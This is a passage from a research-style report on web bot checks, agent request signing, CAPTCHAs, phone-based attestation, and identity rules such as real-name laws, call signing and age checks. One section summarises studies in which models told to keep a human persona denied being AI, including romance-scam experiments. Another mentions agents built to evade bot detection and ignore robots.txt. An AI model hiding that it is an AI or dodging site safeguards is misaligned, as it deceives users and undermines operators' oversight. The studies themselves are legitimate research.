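Part of that gap comes from how the researchers chose the puzzles. They kept a type only if one fast model solved less than 30% of a trial set and people solved more than 90% of a small sample. That model's low score was therefore partly a result of the selection, and other models may share its weaknesses. There were already signs that the gap would not last. One model solved 60% of the puzzles in a jigsaw type on which every other model scored zero. The models tested have since been superseded. Porcelli cites a study in which a solver that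 learned from its attempts overcame each new defence within months.

The cost of running a model might protect a site for longer than the difficulty of its puzzles does, but an attacker could instead hire the paid solvers described in the first section. The best model's run cost about $3,122. Its scores suggest that it attempted a reduced set of 135 puzzles and solved eight, which would be about $390 per solution. Paid solvers would cost five cents per solution even at a hundred times their lowest price for ordinary CAPTCHAs.

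People also fail CAPTCHAs. In *A Usable and Secure Bengali CAPTCHA* (2026), people solved about 90% of the puzzles in the best version and more than 80% in most others. *User Perception of CAPTCHAs* (2024) cites an older survey in which half the users needed at least two attempts. It also cites a test of an audio CAPTCHA, the usual alternative for people who cannot see the images. It was accessible, but fewer than 90% of attempts succeeded.

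If everyone has a 10% chance of failing each attempt at a puzzle, only one person in 1,000 fails three times in a row. If instead one person in ten cannot do the puzzle at all, 100 in 1,000 fail all three attempts. The failure rate is 10% in both cases, so, as in Jharkhand, the average does not show the group that matters most.

Most studies are poorly designed to find people who cannot solve CAPTCHAs. *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (2023) required 1,000 people recruited through Amazon's paid-task marketplace to solve each of ten puzzles before they could continue. This design measures solving times well, but people who cannot solve CAPTCHAs are unlikely to do paid online tasks.

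*ThermoCAPTCHA* (2026) compared Google's reCAPTCHA with a new check that uses a thermal camera, and 20 of its 50 volunteers were visually impaired. It tested those 20 with and without their glasses, so the results are weak evidence about blind people who rely on screen readers. The timing also favoured the new check, because the researchers timed reCAPTCHA from when the puzzle appeared but their own system only from when the user submitted the image.

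### Asking an AI whether it is one

A much simpler check is to ask a system whether it is an AI. The EU's AI Act and a California law already require some AI systems to disclose what they are, and several experiments have tested whether models answer truthfully.

*RealityTest* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, began by asking 784 people in 49 countries what they would say if they suspected they were talking to an AI. Only 31% of the replies included a direct question about whether the speaker was an AI. Others contained questions such as whether the speaker was married or could join a video call, and 37% contained no clear test. Direct questions were least common in scenarios involving deception, such as scams, where a straight answer would matter most.

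The researchers then asked 17 text models and six speech models only the direct questions, with each model in a role such as bank assistant or companion. Text models disclosed that they were AI between 8% and 92% of the time, and speech models between 10% and 57%. An evasive answer did not count as disclosure. The wording of the question explained more of the variation than the choice of model did, so a company that tests its model with a few standard questions may get a misleading result.

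Instructions from whoever deploys the model had a much bigger effect. The three most truthful models of each kind disclosed that they were AI in 75% to 91% of replies when they had no role to play. Giving them a role reduced that to between 52% and 78%, and telling them never to say that they were AI reduced it to between 3% and 27%. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from nearly 90% to below 5% after that one-sentence instruction.

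*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, found an even starker result with older models, none of which admitted to being an AI in any of 300 replies. The researchers told three commercial models to keep up a human persona and asked each one five questions 20 times. One of the questions called the deception unethical and told the model to admit that it was an AI.

A model may also fail to mention that it is an AI without being told to hide it. In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025), models with no professional role mentioned that they were AI in more than 99% of replies, compared with 60% when they played a financial advisor and 24% when they played a neurosurgeon. The questions were about the source of the speaker's expertise, so the replies that didn't mention AI are omissions and not necessarily false answers to a direct question.

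A site therefore cannot rely on a model to disclose that it is an AI if the operator wants to hide this. Romance scammers will write the instruction that suppresses disclosure, while an honest operator has little reason to and may well sign its traffic anyway. Developers could train models to ignore such instructions. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) proposes rules for when a model should disclose, meant to protect users from deception without spoiling role-play they have chosen. But a scammer can switch to a freely downloadable model and retrain it.

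All four experiments took place in conversation, so their disclosure rates are weak evidence of what an assistant would do when filling in a form. When Ana's assistant meets a box labelled "I am not a robot" on the railway's order form, it might tick it like any other field, or it might stop and ask her.

### The trial that nobody has run

Nobody has published an experiment in which a live site required signatures or credentials from a randomly chosen group of visitors. Such a trial could directly measure how much abuse the requirement prevents and how many legitimate visitors it drives away.

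It would not need to be large. A common rule of thumb for the number of people needed in each group is

*n* ≈ 16 × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *d*²

where *p* is the average failure rate across the two groups and *d* is the smallest difference worth detecting. Suppose that 5% of the railway's customers already fail to buy a ticket for some reason, and that the requirement raises this to 15% among the tenth of customers who have no credential. Overall failure then rises from 5% to 6%, and the railway needs about 8,300 people in each group to detect the change. If it looks only at customers without a credential, about 144 in each group are enough.

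Finding those 144 people is harder. The railway could tell from its logs that it had refused an unsigned visitor, but not whether the visitor was a customer, a scraper or a fraudster. Muralidharan and colleagues avoided this problem by surveying households instead of relying on the shops' records. A web trial could recruit people beforehand, including some with old phones, no papers or a disability, and ask them afterwards whether they had managed to buy a ticket.

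A trial on one site would also miss much of what the ratchet argument predicts. Abusers could move to the half of the traffic that needs no signature, which would make the requirement look more effective than it would be if it applied to everyone. Other sites would also not have time to react. Measuring those effects would require randomising whole groups of sites or regions, as the Jharkhand trial did with sub-districts, and waiting long enough for visitors to enrol and for abusers to obtain credentials. Cloudflare and its competitors filter traffic for enough sites to try this, but they also sell the checks, so somebody else should collect the results.

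## Measurements of the live web: who signs and who is blocked

Until somebody runs that trial, evidence about the live web comes from operators' documentation, traffic counts and reports from people who could not get in. These sources provide fairly good evidence of which companies sign and who checks the signatures, but much weaker evidence of how many legitimate visitors lose access.

### Who signs

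*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. Only one, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests. The index also covers ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser with a built-in agent, which did not.

One in thirty is the share of products, and the share of traffic could be quite different. ChatGPT Agent may send far more requests than most of the others, and the 13 agents that automate work inside companies may seldom visit outside websites. According to the project's *Further Details* page, the researchers read public documents and tried demos but ran no experiments, so they would have missed an agent that signed without its maker saying so. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but received substantive comments on only four agents.

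The index predates Google's adoption of request signing. Rijo reports that Google added its agent, Google-Agent, to its list of crawlers on 20 March 2026 and on 4 May published instructions for verifying the agent's signatures. Google signs only some requests and calls the signing experimental. Amazon's agent platform also signs requests, and Rijo also lists Vercel, Shopify and Stytch as having added support for the protocol.

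Google advises sites to keep relying on IP addresses and reverse DNS (a lookup that shows which domain an address belongs to), and to treat signatures as extra evidence. Because Google signs only some of Google-Agent's requests, a site that refused every unsigned request would turn away genuine visits from it. This gives other unsigned agents some protection, as long as an operator of Google's size keeps sending unsigned traffic that sites want.

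Cloudflare's *The age of agents* describes signatures as one of several methods the company uses to authenticate bots, so a bot can be on Cloudflare's list of verified bots without signing its requests. Since August 2025, the company has kept a separate category, "signed agents", for programs that act for individual users, often through a rented remote browser.

The most useful number would be the fraction of legitimate agents' requests that carry a signature, because in the formal models a site's reasons for blocking unsigned visitors change sharply as that fraction rises. Rijo's account of adoption names companies but doesn't give this figure for any operator, so we can't tell from it whether the web is near 5% or 50%.

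### What sites do with the rest

Cloudflare and Google are the main companies that check signatures for other people's websites. *Content Independence Day, one year on* (Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear) reports that more than 20% of the web and 36% of the most-visited sites use Cloudflare's network. These figures include sites that use it for any purpose, and many may have no rule about agents.

Google checks signatures through Cloud Fraud Defense, a platform that has included its CAPTCHA service, reCAPTCHA, since April 2026. The platform sorts agent traffic into "verified" and "suspected", according to Google Cloud's *Fraud Defense release notes* (2026). Site owners can write rules for who gets a CAPTCHA, based on risk score, IP address, User-Agent header, whole network or verified bot identity.

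Being identifiable can also get a program blocked. Since July 2025 Cloudflare has by default blocked crawlers that collect AI training data on every new domain on its network. A crawler that states this purpose is easier to block than one that hides it, which must first be detected. Weiss and colleagues report that more than a third of crawler activity comes from programs, including Google's, that combine purposes such as search and AI training. A publisher who wants search traffic but objects to training cannot separate the two by checking such a program's signature.

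Sites had begun to refuse more AI traffic well before signing was common. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) reported a 336% rise over a year in sites that blocked or redirected AI bots, which could mean a rise from 1% of sites to about 4%, or from 10% to about 44%. TollBit sells the paywall to which many of its customers redirect bots. Sites had some reason to object, since 13.26% of AI bot requests in the second quarter of 2025 violated a site's robots.txt file. The AI Agent Index found that browser agents often ignore these files, and that some developers build their agents to get around bot detection. The developers argue that the agent is acting for a user.

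A refusal at least tells the visitor that something is wrong. Cloudflare is planning responses that would not. Lee and Elmore, in *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*, describe three, due towards the end of 2026:

- The site randomly blocks, challenges or admits suspected bots, so that their developers cannot work out its rules.
- A "labyrinth" leads unauthorised bots through endless AI-generated pages, or gives them useless summaries or false information such as fake prices.
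- Welcome bots, such as shopping agents, wait in a queue instead of being turned away.

The first two would make mistakes very hard to notice. If a classifier mistook Ana's unsigned assistant for a hostile scraper, the assistant might report a false fare for the 8.15 to Lyon, and Ana would have no reason to doubt it. The railway would log the request as successful. With random blocking, the assistant might fail once and succeed a minute later, and she would probably blame her connection.

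### How much traffic is automated

On 3 June 2026 Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, announced that bots had overtaken people online for the first time, and attributed this to the growth of AI agents. TechSpot's *Bots have officially overtaken humans on the internet* put bots at about 56% "of all traffic". Weiss and colleagues also wrote that more than half of Internet traffic was non-human.

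Cloudflare's figure covers only requests for HTML, the file that holds a web page's text and structure. VPNCentral's *Bots Now Outpace Humans in Cloudflare’s Web Page Traffic Data* points out that this leaves out apps, streaming, gaming and email. Al, in *There are now more bots than humans on the internet*, puts the bots' share of HTML requests at 57.5%, but says that people still account for about 65% of activity when apps, video and the like are counted. According to the blog rud.is, Davi Ottenheimer accuses Prince of picking the HTML figure when the same Cloudflare page also gives one for all traffic, which is about two-thirds human.

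Both figures can be right. Take 1,000 requests for HTML, of which bots send 575 and people send 425. A person's browser usually goes on to fetch the images, fonts and scripts that make up the page, while many bots want only the text. If bots make one request per page and people make 2.5, the total is about 1,638 requests, and the bots' share falls to 35%. (The real arithmetic is messier, because the wider count includes apps that never load an HTML page.)

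Other published figures use different denominators. The Next Web's *Dead internet theory becomes measurable fact as AI agents flood the web* cites the technology group Thales, which put bots at 53% of traffic in 2025. Known Agents, a company that helps websites control bots, put them at about 40% in its *2025 Year In Review*. The website No Hacks cites a Cloudflare count that covers only AI crawlers.

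| Who gives the figure | Automated share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Al, from Cloudflare data | 94% | Login attempts |
| Al, from Cloudflare data | 57.5% | Requests for HTML pages |
| The Next Web, from Thales | 53% | Traffic in 2025 |
| Known Agents | About 40% | Website traffic in 2025 |
| Al | About 35% | Web activity including apps and video |
| No Hacks, from Cloudflare data | Just under 1% (AI crawlers only) | All web requests on Cloudflare's network, March 2025 |

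The 94% is high partly because an attacker can try thousands of stolen passwords in the time one person takes to log in, and many people stay logged in for weeks.

The HTML figure matters to publishers that depend on human readers, but it doesn't support the claim of a historic first. VPNCentral notes that in Cloudflare's review of 2025, non-AI bots were already making more HTML requests than people at the start of the year. AI bots averaged only 4.2% of HTML requests over the year. According to rud.is, search crawlers were still the largest group of bots in Cloudflare's data in 2026, by a factor of two, and agents acting for users were the smallest. Agent traffic may well be growing very quickly, but it probably didn't cause the crossover by itself.

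Changing the denominator between two dates can also create an apparent trend. In *bot traffic surpasses human traffic* (2026), FlowingData compared the new figure with one of 30% from nine months earlier and asked whether 90% would come next. If bots already made more HTML requests than people at the start of 2025, the 30% figure probably had a different denominator.

All these counts also depend on a classifier. Botcrawl argues that Cloudflare understates automation because it counts some human-looking programs as people. This could easily happen with a program like xAI's, described in the first section, which sent an ordinary browser's name. People misclassified as programs would instead cause automation to be overstated.

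Exclusion depends more on the share of traffic that does harm than on the share that is automated, because a legitimate visitor, such as Ana's assistant, can also be a bot. Thales classified 40% of all web activity as malicious, far above the 9% in the ticket seller's example in the section on formal models. At 40%, with the same harm per request, the ticket seller would lose more than twice as much from unsigned visitors as it gained from them, even before any legitimate visitor had signed. It would do better to close its website, which real ticket sellers have not done. Either most of the requests that Thales calls malicious do much less harm than the example assumed, or sites already stop most of them by other means.

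### The phone check in reCAPTCHA

Google provides the clearest current case of exclusion by device. On 22 April 2026, *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA* (Zhen, 2026) announced a new challenge in which a person scans a QR code with a phone. Google wants the check to prove that a human is present and to make automated fraud too expensive to be worthwhile.

Google Cloud's *Select challenge types* describes how it works. If Ana buys her ticket on a laptop, the railway's page displays the code. She scans it, her phone runs the verification in a protected part of its processor, and she presses a button to finish. If she is browsing on her phone, the page shows a button instead of the code.

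An Android phone needs version 25.41.30 or later of Google Play Services, a package of Google software that comes with most Android phones. An iPhone doesn't need Google Play Services. Google Cloud's documentation lists iOS 16 as the requirement for iPhones, while a Google support page lists iOS 15.0, with an extra app for some older versions.

The requirement drew little attention at first. PiunikaWeb (2026) found an archived copy of the support page from October 2025, six months before the launch, that required version 25.39.30. The press began covering the requirement on 7 May 2026. Android Authority's *Google's next-gen reCAPTCHA system could spell trouble for de-Googled phones* (2026) reported that the scan appears when reCAPTCHA suspects unusual activity, and that a phone without Play Services then fails "by default". heise online's *Google's new reCAPTCHA* gave a risky order as an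 example of a possible trigger. It said that /e/OS and LineageOS, two versions of Android that come without Google's services, could have trouble. It also mentioned microG, a possible workaround that imitates those services but brings its own security risks.

That month, the developers of GrapheneOS, a version of Android built for privacy and security, published a long objection titled *reCAPTCHA Mobile Verification is bringing the Play Integrity API to desktops*. They argued that the press had missed the main effect of the check, which is to extend a phone requirement to people on Windows or Linux computers. Someone without a smartphone would be locked out of any site that insisted on it. They also said that GrapheneOS users can currently pass the check, even though Google has not certified their phones, if they install Google Play in a sandbox that restricts what it can do.

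GrapheneOS expects this to change. Google already offers apps a stricter test, Play Integrity, which rejects GrapheneOS. GrapheneOS's developers say the test accepts phones that have had no security updates for ten years, and they conclude that it protects Google's market position more than anyone's security. GrapheneOS has an interest in saying this because it competes with Google's version of Android, but the comparison is a good one. If Google only wanted to keep out insecure phones, an obvious thing to check would be when a phone was last updated.

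In July, Doctorow (2026) made a broader objection for the EFF in *Google's new remote attestation scheme is every bit as terrible*. He compared the check to Web Environment Integrity, Google's abandoned plan for verifying browsers, and warned that sites could use such checks to refuse people who block ads or who reformat pages in order to read them. His warning describes what device attestation could do in general, and Google's documents on the QR challenge mention no test for ad blockers.

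On its support page, Google now calls the phone check "experimental" and tells users who cannot complete it to switch to a visual or audio challenge. An earlier copy of the page has no such notice. Google's release notes list the QR challenge as available from 24 July 2026 in Preview, its label for unfinished features. *Google wants you to prove you're human* (McNeal, 2026) reported that Google was also testing a check in which people wave at their webcam, with visual and audio challenges for anyone who can't.

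The reports from May were right that a phone without Play Services fails the scan, but a user who fails it no longer necessarily loses access to the site. It is unclear how long the alternatives will last. Google Cloud says it offers the QR code because sophisticated automation and click farms can sometimes get past visual and audio challenges. Attackers can switch to the alternatives as easily as GrapheneOS users can, so the operator of a site under heavy attack would have a strong reason to want them removed.

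No one can yet reliably estimate how many people are affected. Zhen says that Google's platform protects more than 14 million domains, but this counts every domain it serves, whether or not visitors ever see a QR code. An estimate would also require knowing how many people browse without Play Services and how often reCAPTCHA flags them as suspicious. PiunikaWeb reasonably points out that the harm depends mostly on how often the system makes mistakes.

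Mobile apps may show what happens when users have no alternative to such checks. *Google's Play Integrity Is Locking Privacy-Focused Android Users Out* (Faisal, 2026) collects reports from GrapheneOS and LineageOS users who can no longer use car controls, banking apps and government identity apps. These are individual complaints, so they show that people have been locked out but not how many.

### People who hide their address

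Some people lose access because of the network they use. Tor, a free anonymity network, passes each connection through several volunteers' computers, so a website receives only the address of the last one, called the exit, which many users share.

*Do You See What I See?* (Khattak et al., 2016) remains the usual baseline for how websites treat Tor users. Khattak and colleagues loaded the home pages of the 1,000 most popular websites through every Tor exit and compared the results with those from ordinary connections. They found that 3.67% of the sites blocked Tor. Some sites blocked Tor deliberately, while others had automatic systems that blocked an exit, and therefore everyone using it, after one person misused it.

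The study has two advantages over company dashboards. The researchers knew their own requests were harmless, so every block was a mistake from the visitor's point of view, and they had no commercial stake in the result. But they tested only home pages. A site that showed Tor users its home page but blocked them from searching, logging in or paying would have counted as open, so 3.67% is best read as a minimum for that year.

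The figure is ten years old, and more recent evidence is less direct. The people on shared addresses whom Giotsas and Fayed studied had not tried to hide, but they were also harmed by the practice of judging everyone behind an address together. Mozilla describes obstacles that VPN users meet but does not say how often they meet them, and the warning from rud.is that PACT would hurt Tor users is a prediction.

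Newer tools may combine the two kinds of exclusion. Google's rules let a site demand a CAPTCHA from a whole network, such as a VPN provider's. A GrapheneOS user on that VPN would be more likely to face a challenge and, if it were the QR code, less likely to pass it. People who care about privacy often use both a VPN and such a phone, and studies that examine the two separately would understate the trouble they face.

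### What the logs leave out

Company data share a weakness that better classifiers alone cannot fix: server logs count requests rather than the parties sending them. Suppose the railway refuses 10,000 requests in a day. One script sent 9,950 of them, trying again every few seconds, and 50 customers sent one each before giving up. Because the customers account for only 0.5% of the refused requests, a dashboard would make the blocking look very successful, even though customers were 50 of the 51 parties refused.

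The published figures also don't show how many refusals were mistakes. Lee and Elmore report that Precursor, Cloudflare's tool for judging whether a visitor behaves like a human, made 206 million evaluations in one day. That shows how widely the tool runs, but not how often it is wrong. Zhen reports that Google's platform cut account takeovers by an average of 51% but gives no figure for legitimate customers turned away. Google's release notes advise app developers to adjust their settings if they see many false positives, but developers don't see a false positive when the wrongly blocked customer leaves without complaining.

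Nearly all the companies that publish these numbers sell bot control: Cloudflare, Google, Thales, TollBit and Known Agents. They gain from showing that bots are numerous and that their products stop them. This does not make the numbers false, and these companies can observe traffic that no university can. But they have little reason to look for customers their products drove away from clients' sites, and the clients may not think to ask.

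A site could measure its mistakes by admitting a small random sample of the visitors it would otherwise refuse. Suppose the railway was about to turn away 10,000 separate visitors and let in 100 of them at random. If 30 bought tickets and none of the payments had proved fraudulent after a few months, the railway could estimate that about 3,000 of the 10,000 were customers, with a margin of error of roughly 900 either way. The test would let in a few abusers, but that harm is modest compared with the benefit of learning whether the check costs more than it saves. The test would still miss people who gave up before the railway's system had judged them, such as someone who saw a QR code and closed the page.

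Google could fill part of that gap by publishing how many people saw the phone check, completed it, switched to another challenge or left, broken down by device and network type. Operators could report what share of their requests they sign, and Cloudflare could report what share of the legitimate agent traffic it sees is signed, always with the same denominator. Outside researchers could repeat the Tor study with VPNs and de-Googled phones, and continue past the home page to buying a ticket.

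## Before-and-after studies of earlier identity rules

Most websites do not yet require credentials, so researchers cannot learn the effects of requiring them by measuring the live web. But governments and large companies have already required proof of identity for posting comments, making phone calls, sending bulk email and viewing pornography. Researchers can compare how people behaved before and after those rules took effect.

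The main weakness of before-and-after studies is that other things change at the same time. Suppose abusive posts on a forum fall from 100 a day to 70 after it starts checking identities. If they also fall from 100 to 85 on a similar forum without checks, the best estimate of the effect is a drop of 15 posts a day rather than 30. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It removes the effect of changes that both forums share, but not of changes to the first forum alone, such as hiring new moderators. Three of the four cases below have no good comparison forum.

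### Real names for comments in South Korea

In July 2007 South Korea began requiring its largest websites to verify the identity of anyone who posted a comment, usually against the registration number the state gives each resident citizen. The rule first covered portals with more than 300,000 daily visitors and news sites with more than 200,000. In 2009 the government extended it to sites with more than 100,000. People could still post under a pseudonym, but the site's operator knew who they were and the police could find out.

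*Real Name Verification Law on the Internet* (Daegon Cho, 2011) compared comments from before and after South Korea's real-name rule. Swearing and similar abuse declined, especially among the most frequent commenters. Participation fell at first but recovered. The rule covered every large Korean site at once, which left few comparable sites outside it. The same package of amendments also made sites take down or temporarily block posts when someone complained of defamation, so the identity check may not explain all of the decline in abuse.

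Foreigners and Koreans abroad who had no registration number could not comment. In 2009, Google turned off uploads and comments on the Korean version of YouTube instead of checking names, though users could restore them by choosing another country in their settings.

In July 2011 hackers stole the personal data of about 35 million users of the portal Nate and its sister social network Cyworld. South Korea had about 50 million people at the time. Korean sites had collected registration numbers before the 2007 rule, so the rule did not create the risk of such a theft, but it gave sites another reason to keep the data.

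The Constitutional Court unanimously struck the rule down in August 2012. It found no evidence that illegal posts had fallen significantly, and noted that users had moved to foreign sites. It also considered people without registration numbers, the risk of leaks, and other ways to trace offenders, such as IP addresses. Cho's results don't contradict the court's finding on illegal posts, because most swearing is legal.

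The personhood credentials described earlier would avoid the worst of this, since the site would never receive a registration number that hackers could steal. But the Korean rule probably worked because commenters knew the police could identify them, a deterrent these credentials would lack. Any scheme that relies on state documents would also exclude people without the right one, just as the Korean rule did.

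### Signed telephone calls

STIR/SHAKEN is a set of standards for signing the caller's number on a phone call. In 2019, Congress ordered American phone companies to adopt it because callers could easily display a number that wasn't theirs. The largest companies had to comply by mid-2021. The company where the call starts, rather than the caller, signs the number and chooses one of three levels of attestation.

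TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) gives figures for each level. TransNexus sells call-authentication software, and its data come from hundreds of phone companies that use its products.

| Level | What the signing company vouches for | Share of all calls received | Robocalls among calls at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | It knows the customer, who may use this number | 33.8% | 1.6% |
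| B | It knows the customer, but not whether they may use this number | 5.7% | 3.8% |
| C | Only that the call entered the network through it, for example from abroad | 8.0% | 7.8% |

None of the STIR/SHAKEN levels depends on why the customer is calling, so a company can truthfully give level A to a swindler who rents a number in his own name. This makes STIR/SHAKEN the closest precedent for Web Bot Auth, which also identifies a sender without checking the sender's intentions.

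TransNexus does not publish the share of robocalls that arrive signed, but its other figures allow an estimate. Of every 10,000 calls, 138 are signed robocalls (54, 22 and 62 at the three levels). Robocalls make up 3.2% of all calls, and if that rate includes unsigned calls, there are 320 robocalls in every 10,000 calls and about 43% of them arrive signed. The true figure may be nearer 50%, because TransNexus puts the signed share of all calls at 54.8% but the three levels add up to only 47.5%.

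Robocalls are thus almost as likely to be signed as other calls. In the formal models, blocking unsigned traffic makes little sense when legitimate and abusive callers sign at such similar rates. Only about 4% of unsigned calls are robocalls, so a phone company that refused all unsigned calls would turn away about 25 other calls for each robocall it stopped.

The level of attestation is more informative than the presence of a signature, since robocalls are nearly five times as common at level C as at level A, but refusing all level C calls would block about 12 other calls for every robocall. The levels are also only as reliable as the companies that assign them, which earn money from the calls. TransNexus found that the ten signers with the highest proportion of robocalls gave level A to 71% of the calls they signed. TNS, which sells robocall analysis to phone companies, also reports less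 confidence that a level A call is legitimate. One reason it gives is the SIM box, a device that holds many SIM cards and makes calls look like ordinary mobile calls.

It is hard to say whether signing reduced robocalls. TransNexus began publishing its figures in April 2021, only a few months before the large companies' deadline, and the same rules applied nationwide. Regulators also expanded call tracing and call blocking in those years. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, later proposed more rules on call authentication. In *Statement of Commissioner Olivia Trusty*, issued on that proposal, Trusty (2026) noted that companies had been deploying the technology for roughly five years.

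Small carriers have had the most trouble because the signature travels with a call only over internet-based networks, and many of them still rely partly on older equipment. TNS (2025) found that 84% of traffic between the largest carriers was signed in the first half of 2025, far above TransNexus's figure for calls in general. TNS also found that criminals exploited the older networks. Calls from a rural carrier's honest customers can therefore arrive unsigned, like the criminals' calls, because of equipment the customers did not choose.

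The FCC can also cut off a phone company by removing it from the database where companies must file their plans against robocalls. Other phone companies may not accept calls directly from a company that isn't listed. In August 2025 the FCC removed more than 1,200 companies that had not corrected faulty filings. Probably some of them carried a lot of abuse and others none, but the filings cannot show how many honest customers lost service.

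A phone company needs approval from a central administrator before it can sign calls, but anyone with a web address can publish a key for Web Bot Auth without approval. If robocallers get their calls signed despite the phone system's check, operators of abusive bots should find it even easier to sign their requests.

### Authenticated bulk email

Email resembles Web Bot Auth more closely in its technology, because the sender's identity is a domain name. Three standards help verify that identity. SPF lists the servers that may send mail for a domain. DKIM adds a signature that the receiver checks against a public key published by the domain's owner. DMARC checks that a domain verified by SPF or DKIM matches the one in the "From" line, and lets the owner ask receivers to reject or quarantine mail that fails.

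In February 2024 Google and Yahoo began enforcing rules for bulk senders, which Google defines as those who send about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. These senders must use all three standards, offer one-click unsubscribing and keep spam complaints below 0.3%. No law required the change, but the two companies handle a large share of the world's inboxes. Microsoft introduced similar requirements for its consumer mail in 2025. This is the best real example of the part of the ratchet in which a few large receivers make a voluntary credential hard to do without.

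Google reported that Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a drop of 265 billion. This is good evidence that senders adopted the standards, but weaker evidence that forgery fell, because legitimate mail can also be unauthenticated. For example, a hospital's genuine mail would have been counted until it set up DKIM. The rules also let domain owners publish a DMARC policy of "none", asking receivers to take no action against forgeries, although a domain is much harder to imitate if its owner asks receivers to reject them.

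Spammers can also pass authentication checks. Cloudflare, which sells email security, reported in its *2023 Phishing Threats Report* that 89% of the unwanted messages it detected had passed at least one of the three checks. A fraudster who cannot send mail as rail.example can register rail-refunds.example, publish a key and pass all three. The 2024 rules deal with such senders through the complaint limit, which is based on their behaviour. Any fall in spam since then could therefore be due to the complaint limit or the unsubscribe button, and Google has published no comparison that separates their effects from that of authentication.

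The burden on small senders is modest. Those below the threshold need only SPF or DKIM, plus some basic server settings. A club that used to send its newsletter through a mailing service from a free Gmail address has to get its own domain or risk much of its mail landing in spam folders. Mailing lists and forwarding can break authentication even when nobody has made a mistake, because a forwarded message comes from a new server and a list may alter the text that DKIM signed. Senders can usually fix these problems with an afternoon's work or a paid service, but no study has counted the clubs that gave up.

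### Age checks in American states

Age-check laws are the best studied of the four cases because American states introduced them at different times, so researchers can compare states. Louisiana's law took effect in January 2023, and 24 other states have followed. The laws require sites with a large share of pornography to verify that visitors are adults, not just have them tick a box.

*Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) uses records from a panel of about 550,000 American internet users whose devices carry tracking software. For each state with a law, it compares residents' weekly time on adult sites with that of people in states where Pornhub, the largest such site, was still open. It follows each group from 16 weeks before Pornhub restricted access until eight weeks after.

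Pornhub refused to check ages in most of these states and blocked everyone instead, adults included. Its two biggest rivals ignored the laws. Of every 100 hours that people had spent on the 25 most popular adult sites:

- about 50 were on sites that never restricted access, and continued;
- 30 continued on sites that did restrict access, probably through VPNs that made the visitor appear to be elsewhere;
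- 10 moved from restricted sites to unrestricted ones;
- 10 stopped.

Brown and colleagues inferred the 30-hour figure, because they could see that a device in, say, Texas was still spending time on Pornhub but not whether it used a VPN. The figure also includes viewing by anyone who passed an age check on one of the smaller complying sites, though they expect that to be a small part. The tracking software misses private browsing, which many people use for these sites. The panel contains only adults, whom the laws were not meant to stop. Young adults cut their viewing less than people aged 25 to 44, but households with children cut theirs more than those without, so it remains unclear how teenagers reacted.

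*Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026) compared Google searches in each state with a law to those in a weighted blend of states without one. After three months, searches were down 51% for the main complying site, up 48.1% for a large non-complying site, and up 23.6% for VPN services. This shift looks much larger than the one Brown and colleagues found, since their estimates imply that time on the two main non-complying sites rose by at most 28%. But searches measure interest rather than time, and Google places searchers by their IP address, so someone in Texas who uses a VPN isn't counted in the Texan figures. Brown and colleagues' panel therefore gives the better estimate of how much people moved, and the searches confirm the direction with independent data.

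Neither study measures how many people an age check turns away, because Pornhub didn't offer most of them a check. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring this in *Measuring User Responses to Online Age Verification Mechanisms Through A Deceptive Experiment*. They asked 1,635 people to prove their age before viewing R-rated material, without revealing the purpose of the experiment. Almost everyone (99%) completed the check when it was a checkbox, but only 23% to 27% did when it required a government identity document. People may well give up more readily on a film clip in an experiment than on a train ticket they need.

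### Age checks in the United Kingdom

Britain introduced its main age-check duties on a single day in July 2025. The *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) by Ofcom, which enforces the duties, counted over 69 million completed checks at 32 services in roughly the next five months, 23 times as many as in the previous half-year. Someone who visits several sites may have to pass several checks, so this is not a count of people. The ten most popular pornography sites all now have checks.

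Visits to sites that introduced checks fell sharply. The Independent reported a 31% drop in Pornhub's unique visitors in a single month, which Ofcom thought might reflect visitors' "unwillingness or inability" to complete the check. Ofcom also used traffic estimates for 58 sites to compare those that had introduced checks with those that never had. Traffic to the second group stayed broadly stable on average, though some sites grew. This comparison is weaker than the American ones because the two groups share visitors. Someone who switches from a site with checks to one without lowers the first group's traffic and raises the second's, so the gap between them would overstate the fall in viewing.

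Ofcom used software to record the browsing of a panel of 8 to 14-year-olds. Ofcom's *Children’s Passive Online Measurement pornography services report* describes the panel as nationally representative. In the second round, after the checks began, 8% of the children visited a pornography site within a month, and half of those visited only sites with checks. Of the visits, 87% lasted under 30 seconds, which suggests that many children met a barrier and left.

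The direct before-and-after evidence is much more limited because it comes from five children who visited such sites in both rounds. Their visits to Pornhub fell from 122 to eight, but four of the five visited more sites than before. One 14-year-old boy who had used only Pornhub in the first round visited 25 sites in the second. The children were also older by then, which could have changed what they looked for.

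Since January 2026 the number of top-100 sites with age checks has fallen steadily, because sites without them have become more popular. This is the opposite of the ratchet. Many visitors switched to sites without checks rather than prove their age, and the sites with checks lost advertising income. Enforcement may still change this. In September 2026 Ofcom (2026) opened an investigation into whether Pornhub's owner, Aylo, had met its duties.

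Twelve of the pornography services that Ofcom examined accepted digital identity services, some of which let a person prove their age once and reuse the result elsewhere. Digital identity services accounted for only 2% of completed checks, compared with 68% for estimating age from a photograph of the face. One company dropped digital identity services after a week because the process was long and people abandoned it. Personhood credentials could face the same problem because they also ask people to enrol before they get any benefit, though people may be more willing to set one up for everyday use than for pornography.

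Two other differences limit the comparison with personhood checks. Pornography sites have thousands of close substitutes, so a refused visitor usually goes elsewhere, whereas Ana cannot buy a ticket for the 8.15 to Lyon from a site that ignores the rules. An age check is also easier to run than a personhood scheme because it doesn't have to stop the same person from passing more than once.

### Who does the checking

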